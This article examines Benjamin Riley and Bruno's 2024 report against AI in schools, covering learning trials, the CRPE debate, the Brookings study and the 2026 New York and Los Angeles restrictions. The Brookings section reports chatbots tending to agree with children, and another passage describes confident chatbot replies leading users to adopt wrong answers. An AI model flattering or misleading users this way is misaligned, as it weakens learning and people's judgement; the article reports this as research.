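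Another trial provides evidence against the idea that a good tutor must hold back the answer. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Some got the correct answer and an explanation at once, while others had to work through encouragement and hints first. The students who got answers at once scored higher afterwards, even though the others reported more mental effort. This fits the research on worked examples and counts against the simple version of Riley's argument, in which less effort always means less learning. But the participants were recruited online and had no homework to avoid, so the trial is weak evidence about students who want an answer to copy.

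*The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes how the same shift in the evidence changed Deming's mind. In January 2026 Deming could find only a few high-quality studies, and they showed clearly that AI without guardrails harmed learning. After reading more than 75 studies, most of them randomised trials, Deming found some cause for optimism. Nobody yet knows how long the benefits last. In the new American studies, the follow-up tests that found lasting gains came only three days to a week after the lesson.

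### Offloading and surrender

Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task to an outside tool. In a 2026 preprint, Shaw and Nave distinguish this from what they call "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's judgement as their own without evaluating it. Riley quotes the paper in his guide to resisting AI in schools.

Suppose a pupil has to decide whether $500 will earn more over ten years in an account paying 4 per cent compound interest or one paying 5 per cent simple interest. A pupil who knows that the first account will hold 500 × 1.04¹⁰ dollars, and uses a calculator to get $740, has offloaded the arithmetic but still has to work out that the second will hold $750 and choose it. Another pupil asks a chatbot, reads that compound interest always pays more, and writes that down. That pupil has surrendered the thinking to the chatbot, and would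 have learned just as little from a correct answer.

Shaw and Nave report that people readily consulted an AI when they had one and frequently adopted its answers. They attribute this partly to the AI's fluent, confident replies, which people treat as authoritative and so examine less closely. This supports Riley's view that a chatbot's manner misleads its users, though the study didn't measure what people learned.

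The distinction between offloading and surrender improves on Riley's phrase about automating cognition, which covers both pupils. IE University explains that offloading can free attention for deeper reasoning, while surrender cuts reflection short. But even offloading can harm students if they hand over the task the lesson was meant to teach. A calculator is fine in the savings problem but would defeat the purpose of a lesson on multiplying decimals.

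One possible remedy is to make students try a problem before they can consult the AI. Islam and colleagues tested this in a trial with 42 American undergraduates. Those who had to answer first rated the AI as less credible than those with unrestricted access did, which might make them less likely to let it think for them. But another trial in the Stanford review found no significant learning benefit from requiring an attempt first.

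Teachers can also let a chatbot do their thinking, which is a problem because Riley relies on them to check its lesson plans. Sungu and colleagues gave a general AI tool to secondary teachers in Turkey, who mostly used it to generate teaching materials and accepted these with little revision. Their students became less motivated, although nobody had told them about the AI, so Meltzer's headline advice to keep it from the kids would not have helped. Test scores did not change significantly overall, but they fell among students of teachers whose past performance was below the median.

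### Which students are most at risk

Riley expects the students with the least background knowledge to suffer most. He argues in the mailbag column that learning gets easier the more a person knows, so "the knowledge rich get richer, and the knowledge poor get poorer." Students who know little find school hard, lose motivation, and are then the most likely to let a chatbot do their work, which leaves them further behind. He called this "an equity disaster" and wrote that it was already happening. A year earlier, he had told Toppo that he worried especially about writing, because it is so demanding, and that "no one really needs to worry about the children of privilege", many of whom enjoy learning.

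Low motivation could plausibly lead students to use chatbots heavily, but a knowledgeable student with four assignments due and a grade average to protect may be just as tempted. That student is more likely to notice a bad answer, though, and has less to lose from skipping one exercise.

The evidence is thin and mixed. Chen and colleagues gave 24 Canadian programming students a coding task, some with ChatGPT and some with conventional resources. Beginners with ChatGPT did well on the task but showed little matching gain in understanding, as Riley would predict. In a larger trial, Anand and Idan had 179 undergraduates, mostly engineering students, study machine learning for three days. Those with ChatGPT learned more, and how much they gained was affected by their skill at prompting the AI and checking its output, but not by their grades or prior knowledge. However, engineering students at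 an American university differ greatly from the pupils Riley has in mind, and they were asked to learn the material, not to hand in homework.

A well-designed tool may even help weaker students most. In the Taiwanese programming course that paired a chatbot with an algorithm for choosing problems, the algorithm raised scores on a test taken without AI by 0.15 standard deviations, with larger gains for beginners and students at lower-tier schools. Every student in the trial had the same AI tutor, so the gain came from better-chosen problems. Walker and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether AI narrows or widens the gaps between students. Riley's inference is a reasonable worry, but he stated it as an established fact.

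## How the report was received and what schools did

Education journalists mostly covered the report as the sceptical side of an existing debate. Education Week published Langreo's interview with Riley on the day of release. Less than two weeks later, Toppo covered Riley and Bruno's report alongside one from the Center on Reinventing Public Education (CRPE), a think tank at Arizona State University, which had happened to release its report on the same day as theirs.

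### The argument with Robin Lake

CRPE's *Wicked Opportunities* (2024) came out of a forum in New Mexico that April, where more than 60 policymakers, school leaders and technology developers discussed AI. The question in its preface is whether schools will adapt or "resist and ignore the inevitable". CRPE's director, Robin Lake, wanted states to encourage experiments with AI within limits, and districts to share data so that researchers could find out what works. CRPE also wanted a single organisation to tell companies what schools need, because one developer said that 18,000 districts sending mixed signals would get "crap". It was also worried about unequal access, as suburban districts were more than twice as likely as urban or rural ones to have trained their teachers in AI.

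Riley rejected the premise that AI was known to improve learning. "I don't think anybody has any evidence for that," he told Toppo, since the technology was hardly old enough. CRPE partly agreed, and warned of an influx of niche tools that were "largely unproven". Riley and Lake disagreed more about what schools should do without evidence than about the evidence itself. Lake wanted to run experiments to produce some, while Riley wanted to slow down. The later Khanmigo trial in Tennessee was close to what Lake had asked for, but its modest results fit Riley's position better.

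Riley and Lake also meant different things by "inevitable". Riley told Langreo that AI in schools "absolutely is not" inevitable, but he told Toppo that everybody would probably use it "for something", such as scheduling. He was denying that it would matter much to the core of education. Lake's claim was vaguer. CRPE's *Wicked Problems or Wicked Opportunities?*, her newsletter that August, says the question is "not if AI will shape education, but how". Both claims could be right, since AI also shapes education when pupils use chatbots to do their homework.

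The sharpest conflict is over what schools should teach. CRPE's report recommends emphasising "creative thinking and discernment over factual knowledge". Riley and Bruno make the better case in arguing for background knowledge.

Toppo wrote that Lake and Riley had spent part of that summer disagreeing politely in their newsletters. They may have moved a little closer since. In January 2026 CRPE called the debate "stuck" between people who expect AI to save public education and people who expect it to destroy it. By about mid-year, Lake wrote in her newsletter, *Think Forward*, that the discussion had become heated and that this was "a good thing". Another issue described much talk at two conferences about AI's promise being "still unrealized". But Lake had not given up her position, judging by the title of her issue on the backlash, "The Techlash Is Real. It's Also Not Enough".

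### Reactions from educators

The few educators who wrote about the report liked it. Who-cester's *AI is antithetical to what we are doing in education* (2024), a blog post published two weeks after the release, calls it the best resource the blogger had read on the issue. The post also gives five objections to generative AI, including plagiarism and energy use, so the blogger was already inclined to agree with the report. The host of the podcast My EdTech Life called the report "excellent" and said it covered hazards in assessment, planning and tutoring. A primary-school reading teacher, commenting under the release post, agreed with it warmly but thought the problem would be "getting admin to read it".

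Riley and Bruno thank thirteen people for commenting on drafts. Besides Willingham, they include the education blogger Peter Greene, the teachers Dylan Kane and Michael Pershan, and Jane Rosenzweig, who directs Harvard College's writing centre. Praise from any of them would not be independent.

Published criticism of the report is hard to find. The scarcity of criticism is weak evidence in the report's favour, because a free guide from a new think tank mostly reaches people who already have similar doubts, and the companies it raised concerns about had little reason to respond. Toppo writes that Riley "ruffled feathers" in the education technology world, but he did so by telling schools to slow down and criticising Khan Academy.

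### What Riley means by AI literacy

Riley wants schools to teach AI literacy, but he thinks most programmes with that name only teach people to use the tool and write good prompts. He told Langreo that people should understand how a chatbot works, why they can't trust it to be truthful, and what ethical problems it raises, such as damaging the environment and replicating society's biases.

In My EdTech Life's *Navigating AI and Human Cognition with Benjamin Riley*, Riley gave the example of typing "low-income school" into an image generator and getting a biased picture. If a class did this ten times, pupils in a prompt-writing lesson would learn to add details until the picture looked right. In Riley's kind of lesson, they might list what the ten pictures had in common, compare them with a real school nearby, and trace the difference to the images developers had used to train the generator.

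He also complained on the podcast that many organisations promoting AI literacy are really "advocating for AI". There is some truth in this. Google has a three-year deal with the teachers' organisation ISTE+ASCD to offer AI training to every schoolteacher and college lecturer in the United States. Second Breakfast's *Secret Agent Man* quotes Riley calling the deal a partnership "to destroy US education".

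But Riley's version, a course on why nobody can trust a chatbot, also assumes its conclusion, when the answer varies by task and changes with each new model. Anand and Idan's trial with undergraduates suggests that prompting also matters more than he allows. A class could usefully spend an hour on each kind of lesson.

### From "whether or how" to resistance

Riley was astonished when he first encountered ChatGPT. He recalled on the podcast that he texted his father, a neuroscientist, to ask, "Dad, have we done it?" By 2024 he was urging schools to slow down, and he and Bruno offered their report to help educators decide "whether or how" to use generative AI. His newsletter became more combative in 2025, when he published "AI will not revolutionize education" in May and "Adopt the adversarial attitude toward AI" in July.

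In spring 2026, Riley published an illustrated guide to resisting the idea that AI is inevitable. It offers ten steps for arguing with an "AI-in-education enthusiast". According to Toppo, the 2024 report also started from the claim that AI in education is not inevitable. The report allowed for "promising use cases", but Riley wrote the guide to give arguments to people who have already decided against the technology.

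Cognitive Resonance tells readers to counter the claim that AI is inevitable by citing the research on cognitive surrender, student protests, Khan's admission about Khanmigo, and schools that regret buying every pupil a laptop. Most of this evidence concerns whether AI is useful or welcome, and something useless can still be inevitable. Cognitive Resonance's best reply, in the eighth step, is that policy and social norms can deal with addictive products that companies market to children.

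The guide's most interesting evidence, from Kane, is about Alpha School, a private school company that enthusiasts cite as proof of what AI can do. In 2024–25, when its pupils mostly used an older practice program called IXL, they improved 2.6 times as fast as the national average on a standard test. After the company built generative AI into the whole programme, pupils improved 2.5 times as fast as the average in maths and 2.8 times as fast in reading. There was no control group, and Alpha's pupils are not typical. Still, if AI explained the school's success, adding it throughout the programme should have raised these figures more.

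Audrey Watters, a longtime critic of education technology, called the guide "very useful" (Watters, in *Stuck Character Service*). Although Riley is hostile to AI tools, he does not want to keep the subject out of class. In a 2026 reply to a reader on Cognitive Resonance, he described talking about AI with students as something "we are" going to do, and praised the reader's way of doing it.

Eduwonk's *Ben Riley Says We're Subjecting Kids To An Experiment (With AI)* (2026), published in April, responds to a remark Riley made on a conference panel, not to the guide or the 2024 report. Riley had said that the evidence was so thin that AI in schools amounted to a big experiment. The newsletter mostly agrees, but counts it as the third experiment on the same young people, after social media and the pandemic school closures.

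Eduwonk disagrees with Riley on some points. It calls the claims of "AI doomers" overstated, suggests giving parents more choice, and points out that the existing school system already serves many children badly. That last point is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks leaving schools unchanged is the safe option. To answer it, Riley would have to show that AI leaves pupils worse off than they are now. The trials support him on unrestricted chatbots, but not on well-designed tutors.

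### The Brookings report

In January 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a far larger study of the same dangers. According to an NPR story carried by GBH, its researchers held interviews and focus groups with students, parents, teachers and technology experts in 50 countries and reviewed hundreds of research articles. They called the study a "premortem", an attempt to work out how a plan could fail while there is still time to change it. According to a presentation on the study, *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, the task force began work in September 2024 and later ran Delphi panels, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and revise their views after seeing one another's answers.

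Riley and Bruno used how LLMs work to predict likely problems in class. Brookings reached a similar main concern, mostly by asking people what was going wrong. One student told the researchers, "You don't need to (use) your brain." Brookings concluded that the risks of AI in children's education currently overshadow the benefits, and that the damage so far is "daunting" but "fixable".

That agreement gives both conclusions some support, because the two methods have different weaknesses. An argument from mechanism can overlook what people do in practice, as Riley's case against AI tutors did. Interviews show what people do, or say they do, but can't establish what caused a pupil's poor results. A premortem also involves looking for failures, so it is expected to find many. According to the presentation, the study was meant to start a conversation and not to be "the definitive word". "Overshadow"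 is therefore the considered judgement of many informed people rather than a measurement.

Brookings also looked well beyond lesson planning and tutoring. Its researchers found that chatbots might harm children's ability to form relationships, partly because the software tends to agree with its users. Rebecca Winthrop, one of the study's authors, gave the example of a child who complains about having to wash the dishes. A chatbot will probably sympathise, while a friend would say that everyone washes dishes. The study's examples of benefits include a programme that delivers AI-made lessons over WhatsApp to Afghan girls, whom the Taliban have shut out of secondary school. Riley's comparison of chatbots with a good human teacher doesn't cover these girls, who may otherwise get no lessons at all.

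The Brookings report recommends, among other things, more "antagonistic" AI that challenges what pupils think. Riley had wanted much the same from teachers, but he doubted that a chatbot could provide it. Who-cester (2026) strongly disagreed that the problem was fixable, arguing that generative AI does damage before any child uses it. In Mutantfrog's *AI undermines education and even the Brookings Institution can see it clearly*, a high-school English teacher welcomed a different passage. It warns that work on better AI teaching could obscure the harm from pupils' overuse of AI, which increasingly happens outside the classroom.

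### New York and Los Angeles

Klein (2026) reports in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that on 2 September 2026 the country's two largest school districts restricted students' use of AI in the classroom. Los Angeles barred all students from using AI on district devices for the school year. New York banned AI learning tools up to eighth grade, with some exceptions for special education and English learners. The ban affects nearly 600,000 pupils. The city will switch off the generative AI in about 38 products and drop any product where it can't. High schools may try a few vetted tools, in no more than five classes per school.

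New York did not change its rules for teachers, who may still use AI, with caution, to plan lessons but not to decide grades. The resulting policy is quite close to the distinction Riley made in 2024 between lesson planning and tutoring. Like Riley, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, objected to the word "inevitable". In a statement quoted by News From The States, he said the technology industry wanted people to believe that AI in early education was "not only inevitable, but necessary".

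But there is no sign that Riley and Bruno's report influenced either district. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, traces both policies to parents' concerns about technology in schools, and Mamdani spoke mainly about company profits and children's data. Concern about AI in schools extended well beyond the two cities. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that candidates for Chicago's school board were signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, and that 55 per cent of teachers in an NPR/Ipsos poll said students mostly used AI as a shortcut to avoid work.

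The bans will be awkward to enforce. Google now puts an AI summary above its search results, and Los Angeles has told students not to interact with it, but students can't easily forget an answer they have already read. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that districts probably mean to turn off chatbots and tools that write essays or solve maths problems. Kelly Clancy, a New York mother who leads a group urging caution about AI, called it "a lazy argument" to say that schools shouldn't try because AI is everywhere, and she is right that a partial ban can still be worthwhile.

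The harder problem is that pupils have phones and computers at home. A ban on school devices takes away well-designed tutors during the day, but pupils can still spend the evening using ordinary chatbots, the kind that did harm in the Turkish trial. Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, also told Klein that children from better-off families would learn to use AI anyway and poor children would suffer. Riley fears instead that poor children will use it too much. The evidence doesn't yet show which of them is right.

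New York has promised to assess the effects of its policy carefully. That will be difficult because the ban covers every elementary and middle school in the city at once, leaving no similar schools there for comparison. If the city had started with randomly chosen schools, it could have learned much more about the question Riley and Lake disagreed on.
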